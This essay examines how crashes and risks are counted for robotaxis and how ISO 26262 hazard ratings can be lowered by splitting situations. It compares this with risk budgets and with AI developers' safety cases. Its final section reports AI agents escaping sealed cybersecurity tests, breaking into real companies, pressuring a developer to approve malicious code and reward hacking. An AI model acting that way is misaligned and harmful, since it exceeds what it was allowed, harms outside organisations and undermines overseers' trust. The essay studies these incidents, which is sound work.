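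Other failures have become recognised types. Waymo recalled more than 3,800 cars in June 2026 after at least 13 drove into highway construction zones, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis after cars drive into closed highway work zones* (2026). In another 2026 recall, NHTSA found that Waymo's cars might slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. As a stopgap, Waymo tightened the weather limits on where its cars operate. This is sensible as long as the earlier miles and failures stay in the record.

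Recalls depend on someone finding a pattern. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman describes a car model that crashes more often than others for no identifiable reason. Regulators would have no specific defect to recall, so the most dangerous model on the road could still count as safe enough. A car with thousands of unrelated rare failures would also avoid a recall.

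### One outage or a hundred stalled cars

The 12 school-bus citations came from one software change. They count as one failure in a tally of how often a new release introduces a serious fault, and as 12 in a tally of how often a car endangered children.

The same choice arises when a power outage stops many cars at once. Suppose a fleet's only outage of the year stalls 100 cars, and each needs three minutes of a remote assistant's time. Five assistants would take an hour to clear them all, while the stalled cars could block junctions and fire engines.

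A passenger who wants to know the chance of getting stuck on a trip can reasonably count all 100 stalls. A fire department planning for blocked streets should count outages and record how many cars each one stopped. For predicting how often outages will happen, the 100 stalls are a single observation, because one outage caused them all. One outage in a year is consistent with a long-run average between one in forty years and five or six a year, and counting the cars doesn't narrow that range.

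Fixing one type of failure can also create another. In August 2023, a long line of stalled Cruise taxis blocked streets in San Francisco's North Beach. Koopman suggests that criticism of such episodes may have encouraged Cruise to design cars that cleared the road quickly after a collision. A company that counted only blocked lanes would have seen that design as an improvement, even after October 2, when a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian while pulling over after a collision.

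### Comparison with human drivers

Companies often respond to a bad incident by pointing to their overall record. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven about 271 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. Waymo calculates that human drivers covering the same distance in those areas would have had 841 more crashes that injured someone. A separate study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety covered about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

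| Study | Crashes counted | Waymo compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, to June 2026 | Serious injury or worse | 95% fewer |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | Any injury | 82% fewer |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | Any airbag deployment | 82% fewer |
| IIHS, 2021–2024 | Police-reportable, all four cities | 68% fewer |
| IIHS, 2021–2024 | Police-reportable, Phoenix | 76% fewer |
| IIHS, 2021–2024 | Police-reportable, Los Angeles | 71% fewer |
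| IIHS, 2021–2024 | Police-reportable, San Francisco | 35% fewer |
| IIHS, 2021–2024 | Police-reportable, Austin | More |

The Austin figure comes from Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), and the other city figures come from ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). Because the figures differ by city, the overall figure depends on where the cars drive. If Waymo had driven more of its miles in San Francisco and fewer in Phoenix, its advantage would have looked smaller with the same cars and software.

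The human crash rate also depends on which roads are counted. Liu and Feng's draft put the average for US drivers at about 1.9 crashes per million miles. Compared with that figure, Waymo's rate of 1.28 would be a third lower instead of two-thirds lower, though the two sources may count crashes differently. Waymo's results imply that human drivers have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, almost as many as the IIHS found for police-reportable crashes of every severity. The two benchmarks evidently measure different things, probably in part because Waymo uses human crash rates on surface streets, which leaves out motorways.

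Severity matters because the worst crashes are the rarest. Waymo counts 55 fewer serious-injury crashes, a 95% reduction, which implies about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Because three is so few, allowing for chance in that count alone puts the true reduction anywhere from about 85% to 99%, which is still large. Deaths are rarer again, and even 271 million miles is less than the 300 million without a fatal event that the rule of three would require.

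The human rate of 58 serious-injury crashes in 271 million miles is one every 4.7 million miles. If Cruise's fault had recurred as often as the company estimated, and had seriously injured someone each time, it alone would have caused serious-injury crashes at 5% to 47% of that rate.

The type of crash counted is the easiest part of the benchmark to choose favourably. For its first million driverless miles, Cruise reported 54% fewer collisions than human drivers, 73% fewer with a meaningful risk of injury and 92% fewer in which its car was the main contributor, according to IoT World Today's *GM’s Cruise Reveals Its Driverless Safety Record*. The last category could leave out a crash like the one in October, which another driver started. Waymo avoids this problem by counting crashes regardless of fault.

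Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also object that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, complains that crash data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. Koopman adds that a new, well-equipped robotaxi should not get credit for beating a population that includes drunk drivers and twenty-year-old cars.

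Waymo's defenders can reply that it compares its cars with human drivers in the same cities, that its research has passed peer review and that the independent IIHS also found a large advantage. Whether the benchmark should include drunk drivers depends on the question. Someone who wants to know whether robotaxis reduce injuries should compare them with the drivers they replace, including the drunk ones. A sober passenger deciding whether to drive or take a robotaxi needs a comparison with sober drivers, and the robotaxi's advantage over them is probably smaller.

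A good average is also weak evidence about the next software release. The IIHS data end in 2024, before the release that made Waymo's cars pass school buses, and those incidents would not have appeared in crash statistics anyway because nobody was hit. Koopman calls a cluster of incidents with something in common a risk hot spot. In one of his hypotheticals, driverless cars cut US road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every victim is a child in a school crossing. He doubts that the public would accept this, and proposes that, besides matching human drivers on average, a car should have to meet several other requirements, such as posing no extra risk to any identifiable group of road users.

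This would stop a good average from hiding a dangerous class. But any fleet will look worse than human drivers in some class if critics search through enough of them, so the classes need to be named in advance. Human drivers need to face the same test. In the January incident in Austin, five of the six vehicles that passed the bus were not Waymo's. Before it decided on the recall, Waymo considered how often human drivers pass school buses, but its filing gives no figures. Austin's bus cameras record both kinds of driver, so their footage could be used for a comparison if someone also measured how often each kind meets a stopped bus.

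### Edge cases and unforeseeable events

Cruise's chief executive called the October crash an "edge case", and cited its rarity and the company's overall record as reasons to keep the fleet running. Koopman would rather define an edge case as something missing from a car's training data, and he argues that rarity does not excuse a failure when the harm could be severe. He also argues that a lack of injuries does not excuse a failure, because a car that passes a school bus without hurting anyone may have been lucky.

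He also points out that an edge case can consist entirely of common things. A car should stop at a stop sign and then go, even if a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole. But if a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign around. The person, the pole and the sign are all common in training data, but the combination is rare. With enough such combinations, a company could describe almost any failure as an edge case.

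There is still a fair case for calling some events unforeseeable. Cruise employees argued that the woman had already walked well past their car's lane, and that nobody could reasonably expect another car to hit her and throw her back into it. One called tracking her through that collision an "insane hypothetical". Koopman himself accepts that developers can't find every edge case and that some crashes are reasonably unavoidable. If anticipating every combination of events were a condition for driving, neither driverless cars nor human drivers would be allowed on the road.

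The argument is much stronger for the first impact than for the dragging. The woman was in the taxi's lane for less than a second before it hit her, and a human driver might well have hit her too. But a person ending up under the car is an ordinary result of hitting a pedestrian, and engineers could plan for it without foreseeing the other driver. Cruise's own technical investigators conceded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking.

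Koopman suggests that a car should wait briefly for a remote assistant after a collision. This would sometimes leave it blocking traffic but would protect people in many kinds of crash that nobody had listed. Whether the October crash was foreseeable therefore depends partly on how specifically it is described, as with functional and concrete scenarios. Engineers could anticipate that someone may be under the car, even though it is hard to anticipate that another car will throw a pedestrian into its lane. An event that no engineer could have foreseen still belongs in the failure count, because excusing the company does not make the next one less likely.

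## How hazard analysis limits the splitting of risks

Cruise estimated how often its fault would recur only after one of its taxis had dragged someone. Carmakers also have to judge faults before a car goes on sale, when there are no crashes to count. They use hazard analysis, in which engineers list dangerous events and rate the risk of each. The main standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions of a car's electrical and electronic systems. Its rules for hazard analysis are in Part 3 of *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), which ISO has marked for revision. Engineers who follow these rules have to divide driving into situations, and a finer division can lower the rating of every situation. One clause prohibits lowering ratings this way, but it relies on the engineers' judgement. Later proposals limit the total risk instead.

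### Severity, exposure and controllability

Engineers start with a malfunction, such as brakes that apply themselves, and pair it with a situation where it could hurt someone, such as driving on a motorway. They then rate how badly it could injure people (severity), how much time cars spend in that situation (exposure), and how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm (controllability).

| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
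|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Almost never | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Very low | At least 99% of drivers avoid harm |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Under 1% of driving time | 90–99% of drivers avoid harm |
| 3 | Life-threatening or fatal injuries | 1–10% of driving time | Under 90% of drivers avoid harm |
| 4 | – | Over 10% of driving time | – |

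If a situation lasts only a moment, engineers rate its exposure by how often it arises, and one that arises a few times a year is rated E2. They don't rate how often the malfunction happens, because they use the analysis to decide how rare the malfunction must be.

The three classes determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), a grade from A to D that sets how strictly engineers must develop the function. The standard uses a lookup table, but *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives the shortcut of adding the class numbers. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest grade, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. If the sum is 6 or less, or any class is 0, the function gets no ASIL and needs only ordinary quality management.

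A higher ASIL brings stricter requirements, which make development slower and more expensive. For example, the standard usually limits dangerous random hardware failures to one per 100 million hours for ASIL D and one per 10 million hours for ASIL C or B. Developers therefore have a financial reason to prefer a lower grade.

### Splitting one situation into a hundred

Suppose a malfunction could kill people whenever a car is on a motorway, and the driver could do nothing about it. Its severity is S3 and its controllability is C3. Cars spend 20% of their driving time on motorways, so the exposure is E4 and the malfunction rates ASIL D.

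An engineer could instead list ten motorway situations, such as five levels of traffic on wet and dry roads. Dividing each of these into ten speed bands would give a hundred. For simplicity, suppose the situations in each list are equally common.

| Situations on the list | Driving time in each | Exposure | Sum | ASIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | E4 | 10 | D |
| 10 | 2% | E3 | 9 | C |
| 100 | 0.2% | E2 | 8 | B |

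With either of the longer lists, the engineer could allow ten times as many dangerous hardware failures, even though the car is the same and spends as much time on motorways as before. The parts still add up to the original 20%, as with failure types that share a denominator, but the engineer compares each part with the thresholds separately.

If the original situation filled 12% of driving time, splitting it into just two situations of 6% each would lower the grade from ASIL D to ASIL C.

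### What clause 6.4.2.7 requires

ISO 26262-3:2018, clause 6.4.2.7, requires engineers to ensure that the level of detail in their list of situations does not lead to "an inappropriate lowering of the ASIL". The standard adds that they can avoid this by aggregating similar situations. In the example, the engineer would have to merge the hundred situations back into motorway driving, which rates ASIL D.

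The word "inappropriate" is there because a finer list can also correct a rating that was too high. Suppose the malfunction is deadly only at high speed, which accounts for 2% of driving time, and would cause light injuries in the other 18%. The two situations then rate ASIL C and ASIL B instead of ASIL D. *A Scenario-Based Approach to Assess Exposure for ASIL Determination* (2014) warns that the standard's own tables of example situations may give too high an exposure value.

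Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe another good reason to narrow a situation. The controllability rating may include only what the driver and other road users do to avoid a crash. If something else would often prevent the crash, engineers can account for that in the description of the situation, which may lower the exposure. For instance, unwanted braking is much less dangerous when no vehicle is close behind, so an engineer might reasonably count only the time when a vehicle is close behind.

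The standard doesn't define "similar", so an engineer could treat wet and dry motorways as different situations because tyres grip less in the rain. That difference doesn't justify rating them separately if the malfunction is equally deadly and uncontrollable on both. A sensible check would be to add up the shares of driving time for all situations in which a malfunction has the same severity and controllability, and rate the total. This would return the hundred motorway situations to ASIL D, while the malfunction that is deadly only at high speed would stay at ASIL C.

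The check doesn't catch every split, because severity and controllability are also partly matters of opinion. Suppose an engineer splits the 12% situation in half and decides that 91% of drivers could avoid harm in one of the halves. The halves now differ in controllability, so the check no longer merges them, and they are rated ASIL C and ASIL B instead of D.

The standard's definition of an operational situation, a "scenario that can occur during a vehicle's life", is little help either. *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2017) criticises it as vague for automated driving. Both "driving" and "turning left in the rain at dusk" fit the definition.

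Using a list of situations that someone else wrote can limit this freedom. The German Association of the Automotive Industry publishes one with exposure classes, according to *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020). An engineer who uses it can't invent situations to suit a particular malfunction, but could still combine entries such as "motorway", "rain" and "night" into a situation that accounts for a very small share of driving time.

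Clause 6.4.2.7 also leaves a larger gap, because it applies to the situations listed for a hazard and not to the car as a whole. A car with a thousand hazards at ASIL B probably carries more risk than a car with ten, but the rating procedure has no step that adds them up, and there is no published limit to compare the sum with. *Risk Management Core* (2023) points out that ISO 26262 does not state what level of risk its designers considered acceptable when they defined the ASILs.

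### The Quantitative Risk Norm

*The Quantitative Risk Norm* (Warg, Johansson and colleagues, 2020) proposes that developers of automated cars start by setting a budget for each class of harm, the highest total frequency at which the car may cause it. A developer might set separate budgets for light injuries, moderate injuries and deaths, and others for lesser problems such as frightening a pedestrian.

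The developer then divides all possible incidents into types that form a partition, so that every incident belongs to exactly one type. Each type gets a maximum frequency, and keeping below it becomes one of the car's safety goals. If $f_{j,k}$ is the frequency at which incidents of type $k$ cause harm of class $j$, and $F_j$ is the budget for that class, the car must satisfy

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} f_{j,k} < F_j \quad \text{for every class } j$$

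The numbers in this example are invented, and rates are per billion hours of driving. In the example, as in an illustration from Warg and colleagues' paper, 70% of the slowest collisions with pedestrians or cyclists cause light injuries and 30% cause moderate ones.

| Incident type | Allowed incidents | Light injuries | Moderate injuries | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits a pedestrian or cyclist below 10 km/h | 80 | 56 | 24 | 0 |
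| Hits a pedestrian or cyclist at 10–70 km/h | 20 | 4 | 14 | 2 |
| All other incidents that injure someone | 42 | 30 | 10 | 2 |
| Total | 142 | 90 | 48 | 4 |
| Budget | – | 100 | 50 | 5 |

The totals are within all three budgets. If the developer splits the faster collisions into weekday and weekend ones and allows 20 of each, the totals rise to 62 moderate injuries and 6 deaths, both over budget. The developer has to divide the original 20 between the two new types, so the split doesn't allow any more collisions.

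Developers still have to choose the types, and Warg and colleagues suggest two criteria. Developers must be able to work out how much each type contributes to each class of harm, and engineers must be able to use the distinction when they design the car. Separating collisions at 17 km/h from collisions at 19 km/h is probably too fine, while a boundary at 10 km/h makes sense if the risk of severe injury rises quickly above it. Pedestrians with haemophilia are at greater risk than others, but giving them their own type would be useless because the car can't recognise them.

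Because every incident belongs to exactly one type, a developer can't exclude an incident by calling it unprecedented. A Cruise robotaxi hit a woman in San Francisco at about 30 km/h, and the crash would count as a collision at 10–70 km/h no matter how she came to be in its lane. But types based on impact speed wouldn't cover her injuries from being dragged, unless the developer also counted harm after the impact.

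The budgets limit how much harm the car may do but not who suffers it. Warg and colleagues note that the public would hardly accept a car if all the deaths in its budget were children, even if the total was low. Preventing this would require a separate limit for the group at risk, as in Koopman's example of deaths at school crossings.

### When the car controls its own exposure

ISO 26262 treats exposure as a fact about the world that engineers can look up. This works reasonably well for a car with a human driver, since a hidden fault in the brakes doesn't change how often people drive on motorways. An automated car sets its own speed, route and distance from other vehicles, so it partly determines which situations it faces.

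Warg and colleagues give the example of a fault that limits braking to 4 m/s² on dry asphalt. For an ordinary car, engineers would estimate how often drivers need to brake much harder than that. For an automated car, how often this happens depends on how the car drives. If its developer programs it to avoid braking harder than 3 m/s² for comfort, it will leave larger gaps and seldom need more than 4 m/s².

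The developer could then be reasoning in a circle. Hard braking is rare because the planning software leaves large gaps, so the fault gets a low exposure class and a low ASIL. But if engineers develop the planning software less strictly as a result, it may stop leaving those gaps. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) raises the same objection to an earlier risk model that took exposure as given.

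A single exposure figure is also a poor guide to exposure at a particular place or time. Snow depends on the season, and pedestrians run into the road much more often on some streets than on others. Warg and colleagues propose letting the car use local information and adjust its driving to stay within the budget.

*A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) applies this idea to speed. It divides the average time between encounters with pedestrians by the required time between accidents, which gives the highest acceptable chance of hitting a pedestrian in one encounter. Suppose the limit is one accident per 10 million hours. If the car meets a pedestrian once every 1,000 hours on a motorway, the limit allows it to hit at most one in 10,000 of them. On a city street with ten pedestrians an hour, the limit allows at most one in 100 million. If the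 car isn't expected to meet the requirement at its current speed, it has to slow down.

Splitting roads into finer types does not weaken this rule. Every type has to meet the same limit per hour, so the average over all roads must meet it too.

### A budget for a traffic-jam system

BMW used a similar method for its first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, which works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. The framework that Werling and colleagues describe sets limits on injuries and deaths per hour that are below the rates for human drivers. These limits apply to the total across all hazard scenarios. During development, engineers give each scenario a provisional share of each limit, which they can later move to another scenario.

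In one of their simplified examples, a stopped vehicle partly blocks the lane. The automated car meets this once every 50 hours, will certainly crash if it doesn't react, and has a 10% chance of killing someone if it crashes. If the scenario's share of the budget is one death per billion hours, the highest acceptable chance of failing to react is

$$\frac{10^{-9}}{\frac{1}{50} \times 0.1} = 5 \times 10^{-7}$$

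or one in 2 million encounters. Splitting the scenario would not loosen this limit, as long as the parts shared its budget. Under ISO 26262, the same hazard rates only ASIL B, because its exposure is E2.

Hazards that seem too small to deal with also have to count towards the total risk. Werling and colleagues estimate that a tree falling just in front of the car would cause severe or fatal injuries 0.6 times per billion hours, and they accept this risk without any countermeasure. In their example, human drivers cause such injuries 150 times per billion hours. The rate for the tree is only 0.4% of that, but 250 hazards of the same size would add up to the human rate.

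Developers can also lower the risk by excluding difficult conditions, such as rain, from the system's operational design domain. Werling and colleagues point out that this may tighten the limits, because human drivers may also have fewer accidents in the remaining conditions, and the system has to be safer than they are there. This seems a good safeguard against choosing the domain to make the car look safer.

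### Cumulative limits in aviation and nuclear power

Aviation regulators have used a budget of this kind for decades. They usually limit each catastrophic failure condition in a large airliner to one occurrence per billion flight hours. According to the European guidance AMC 25.1309, they derived this number from an overall limit of one serious accident caused by aircraft systems per 10 million flight hours. They assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided the overall limit equally among them.

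The assumption of a hundred failure conditions is arbitrary, as the guidance states. If engineers listed a thousand conditions and each only just met its limit, the total risk would be ten times what the regulators intended. But engineers define a failure condition by its effect on the aircraft and combine all the faults that could produce it, so they can't create new conditions simply by listing more causes.

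*Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems, borrows the figure of one in a billion for automatic emergency braking but applies it as a limit on all of the system's failure modes combined. The paper weights each failure probability by how often the car meets the conditions for that failure. Splitting a condition therefore doesn't change the total, and the developer doesn't have to guess the number of failure modes in advance.

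Nuclear engineers face a related problem when they decide which hazards to leave out of a risk assessment. For older US plants, they usually left out an external hazard, such as a flood, if it added less than one in a million to the yearly chance of core damage. Newer designs are typically at least ten times safer against failures that start inside the plant, so a hazard just below that threshold could make up a large part of a new plant's total risk. US guidance now tells analysts to adjust the threshold to the plant's baseline risk.

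A relative threshold still needs a check on the sum of the hazards left out, and the initial list of events has to be complete. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Technology-Inclusive Identification of Licensing Events for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026) asks designers to start with "a blank sheet of paper" instead of relying on predefined lists. Under one of the regulations it supports, the events must collectively range from ones operators expect to very unlikely sequences.

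### Objections to budgets

The most obvious objection to a budget for deaths is that it looks like permission to kill a certain number of people. Warg and colleagues accept that this may seem controversial and reply that current standards already contain such limits implicitly. They're right that an ASIL also accepts some risk, but a company may be reluctant to write down a number that it would have to defend to a victim's family.

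There is also no agreement on what the number should be. ISO 21448, a companion standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction, lists several ways to justify a limit, according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025). Developers can match comparable systems, show that the new system reduces risk overall, or reduce the risk until no further measures are feasible. These methods could lead to quite different budgets for the same car.

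Even after choosing a limit, developers have to decide which crashes count towards it. Werling and colleagues exclude collisions that other road users cause through misconduct and that the automated system can't prevent. This is reasonable if the figures for human drivers exclude the same kind of crash. But in a case like Cruise's first impact, the company and its critics might disagree about what the system could have prevented.

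Verification is probably the harder problem. Werling and colleagues estimate that BMW would need about 2 million encounters with a partly blocked lane, all without a failure, to show that a car fails in at most one in 2 million of them. At one encounter every 50 hours, that is 100 million hours of driving. The rule of three would require three times as much driving.

One proposed solution is to combine several sensors and test each separately, which is easier than testing the whole system. In one example, a car brakes if at least two of its camera, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, one sensor misses no pedestrians, another misses one and the third misses two. If their failures are independent, the combined system should miss about one pedestrian in 91,000. Testing the whole system to show this would take about a hundred times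 as many encounters.

The saving depends on the sensors failing independently. If spray from a lorry blinded two sensors at once in one of every 10,000 encounters, the car would miss about ten times as many pedestrians as the estimate suggests, and 1,000 test encounters would have a 90% chance of including no such case. Werling and colleagues treat independence only as a first approximation. They train the sensors' software on separate data and model the dependence between sensors at a later stage, but modelling it also requires data on rare conditions.

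Dividing a risk budget among many incident types makes each limit smaller and harder to verify, so the total would be easier to test. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) distinguishes limits for individual scenarios from global limits on the whole vehicle. Developers have to check the global limits with data from cars in operation. If the limit is a few deaths per billion hours, a fleet could exceed it for a long time before anyone had enough data to tell.

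## How AI safety cases argue from past models

Risk budgets only work if engineers can estimate how often each kind of incident will happen. Nobody has such estimates for the worst things a language model might do, such as secretly corrupting the research its developer relies on. AI developers instead argue that the risk is low, partly because earlier models didn't do these things. That record is only relevant if the new model belongs in the same reference class as the earlier ones.

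### Claims, arguments and evidence

In a safety case, a developer starts with a claim, such as "this model will not sabotage our research while our staff use it for coding". The evidence might include test results, monitoring logs and the record of earlier models. The developer then explains why the evidence supports the claim, usually by breaking the claim into smaller ones.

The claim already sets one reference class, since it covers this model and these users but not customers or later versions. To use the record of earlier models, the developer also has to decide which of them are similar enough to count. Using test results also requires assuming that the tests resemble the situations the model will face in use. For example, ten thousand good results in a sealed test environment are weak evidence of how a model will behave with an open internet connection.

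### Proven in use

Car engineers have rules for arguing from a record. Under Part 8 of ISO 26262, a manufacturer can reuse a component without repeating all the usual safety work if the component is "proven in use". For the strictest grade, ASIL D, this takes about 1.2 billion hours of use without a potentially dangerous failure, or four years for a million cars that each drive 300 hours a year. The figure comes from the same formula as the rule of three, with 70% confidence instead of 95%:

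$$\frac{-\ln 0.30}{10^{-9}\text{ per hour}} \approx 1.2 \text{ billion hours}$$

The main objection to such arguments is that a changed system may no longer belong to the class whose record is cited. The standard therefore requires the component and its conditions of use to stay the same or very nearly so. Even an unchanged component can leave the class if its surroundings change. In 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket was destroyed less than a minute after launch. An inquiry board led by Jacques-Louis Lions traced the failure to guidance software that had worked on Ariane 4. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4, so a number in the software became too large for the space reserved for it.

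Language models are a poor fit for this kind of argument because developers replace them every few months, usually with models that can do things the old ones couldn't.

### Anthropic's February 2026 report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covers sabotage, in which a model uses its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic rated this risk "very low but not negligible". The report concentrates on Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model. Its first claim, made before considering any test results, is that a model trained by Anthropic's current methods is unlikely to have dangerous goals that it pursues consistently across situations.

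Experience with earlier models is one of three grounds for this claim. The other two are that training gave little incentive to seek power and that researchers found power-seeking models hard to produce on purpose. Anthropic had seen no warning signs that any earlier model was pursuing a harmful goal, and it probably would have if one had been, because people had used those models so widely, sometimes for important work. It concluded that its training process tends to produce models without such goals, and that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to its predecessor, Opus 4.5, for the same to be true of it.

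Anthropic's argument from past models uses Claude models with similar training and capabilities as its reference class, and Anthropic warns that the argument does not cover all its future models. A new model would fall outside the class if its training differed greatly, if it were dramatically more capable than its predecessor, or if the predecessor had shown warning signs. Someone who secretly tampered with the training data could also produce a very different model by almost the same process. A model that never misbehaved where anyone might notice would also have a clean record, whatever its goals. Anthropic thinks current models are very unlikely to become that careful without some earlier, clumsier failure.

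Outsiders can't fully check whether Opus 4.6 belongs in the class because Anthropic redacted some details of how it differs from Opus 4.5 to protect intellectual property. Anthropic judged the differences to be moderate and small enough for the argument to hold. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) complains more generally that AI companies do not make standardised claims about risk that others could verify.

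Earlier Claude models also provide less evidence than the vast number of conversations with them suggests. If a model's goals come from its training, all the conversations with one model are close to a single observation. Anthropic lists 17 models released before Opus 4.6. Even if all 17 were free of dangerous goals and similar enough to the next model to count as evidence, the 95% upper bound on the chance that it has such goals would be 16%. If only Opus 4.5 is similar enough, the bound is 95%. Most of the support for calling the risk "very low" therefore has to come from tests, capability limits and safeguards. Anthropic agrees that experience with earlier models is not enough by itself.

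How strongly a clean record suggests safety also depends on how likely a failure was to be noticed. Suppose there was a 10% chance beforehand that the earlier models had dangerous goals. The clean record lowers that chance to 1.1% if such goals would have been discovered 90% of the time, but only to 5.3% if they would have been discovered half the time.

Anthropic expected to hear about many of the most serious incidents from the people affected. But in January, the month before the report, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems during a cybersecurity test, and Anthropic did not discover this until August. Anthropic reached two of the organisations affected by three similar incidents, and neither had noticed anything, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

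The January incident does not refute the claim about consistent goals, because Anthropic found no sign that its models were pursuing any goal beyond solving the exercise. In the February report, Anthropic had also allowed for rare misbehavior in situations nobody had tested, and conceded that its case against such misbehavior was weaker. It made that exception before it knew about the incident, so it did not redefine the reference class to fit the incident. Still, the lack of warning signs was weaker evidence than it seemed in February.

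### From the pilot report to August 2026

Anthropic (2025), a pilot for this kind of report, focused on Claude Opus 4 and set conditions under which its argument would also cover later models. It left out most of the evidence from Opus 4's deployment because a new model has no such record on its release day. Opus 4.1 met the conditions, but Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, both released before Anthropic finalised the report in October, did not. Stating the conditions in advance is good practice, even though newer models fell outside them within months.

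Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers Mythos 5 and a more capable unreleased model called Model 2. According to a Benzinga article on Webull, the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low, partly because of uncertainty after its models' break-ins.

| Report | Main models | What past models support | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 pilot | Opus 4 | Limits on capability and deception | Very low, not negligible |
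| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Dangerous consistent goals are unlikely | Very low, not negligible |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5, Model 2 | Severe, pervasive misalignment of an unknown kind is unlikely | Low |

In its August argument, Anthropic separates known kinds of misalignment from unknown ones and argues that the expected harm from the known kinds is low. The division is reasonable, but a failure moves from unknown to known when somebody discovers it. The January break-in was still unknown in February but known by September, and it should still count as evidence of how often Anthropic's tests miss something. Anthropic also says that capabilities and tendencies could change suddenly with scale, which would make earlier models poor evidence about later ones.

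Between reports, Anthropic sometimes bases a new model's rating on an earlier model's. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated July 24, Anthropic argued that Opus 5 showed no new worrying traits and was no more capable overall than Fable 5, which it had rated as very low risk. Six days later, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins, one of which involved Mythos 5, another configuration of the same model as Fable 5. Fable 5's safeguards would have blocked that attack, so the two configurations may deserve different ratings, but the disclosure still changed the evidence behind the comparison between Opus 5 and Fable 5.

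A long chain of such comparisons can also fail even when every step looks safe. If each new model had a 5% chance of differing from the last in a way that mattered, there would be a 40% chance of at least one such difference over ten models.

### Break-ins during cybersecurity tests

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had left a sealed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched its own logs and found three incidents, and in August it found the January one. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) reports that Meta's model had entered one company's systems, and The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) reports that Google's had entered three. Before the Meta and Google cases came to light, the programmer Willison (2026) had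 already called this "something of a pattern".

The argument that the incidents were separate misconfigurations is strongest for Anthropic's own four. The same outside partner built all four misconfigured exercises, and in July Anthropic described the first three as closer to operational failures. If that is right, the remedy is to check the test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks partners to confirm that the environment is sealed and the exercise solvable, to tell the model what is off limits, and to monitor runs as they happen. On this view, the next test should be safe if it passes those checks, and another company's break-ins would have little bearing on it.

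But a misconfigured connection does not explain the other cases with known causes. OpenAI's agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model pressured a real developer to approve malicious code during that test. The models reached the internet in three different ways, and each time they acted against outsiders while pursuing their task.

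By September, Anthropic had revised its view and attributed the incidents to biased reasoning, in which models explained away evidence that their surroundings were real, and to recklessness in pursuing the task. It had seen milder forms of both before, so it did not regard the incidents as a new kind of misalignment.

Anthropic also has some evidence of a cause that several developers could share. It trained a model on 80 real training environments in which models could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked other organisations, while Anthropic's production models misbehaved less. Any developer whose training rewards cheating might get similar results, though Anthropic doesn't think this was the only cause of the incidents.

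A class that covers all four developers would also not be invented after the fact. In a June progress report, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, already listed breaking out of test environments as an example of "overreach", in which an agent knowingly exceeds what its user intended. METR had assessed agents at the same four companies together in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

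The broad class still groups together failures that differ in ways that matter for prevention. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise permitted the attack. It went ahead much less often when Anthropic replayed the situation with clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Mythos 5 usually continued when Anthropic made it clearer that the target was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Clearer instructions might therefore have prevented Opus 4.7's attack but not Mythos 5's.

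Both explanations can be partly right, because the chance of a break-in has two factors:

$$P(\text{break-in}) = P(\text{opening}) \times P(\text{model uses it} \mid \text{opening})$$

Better test environments reduce how often models encounter openings for harmful action, and better training reduces how often they act on them. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, the share of runs with severely harmful actions fell from roughly 80% for Mythos 5 to 30% for two newer models. If openings became three times as common, they would cancel that improvement. The two factors aren't fully separate, since OpenAI's agents made their own opening. A more capable model may find more openings, much as an automated car partly controls its own exposure to danger.

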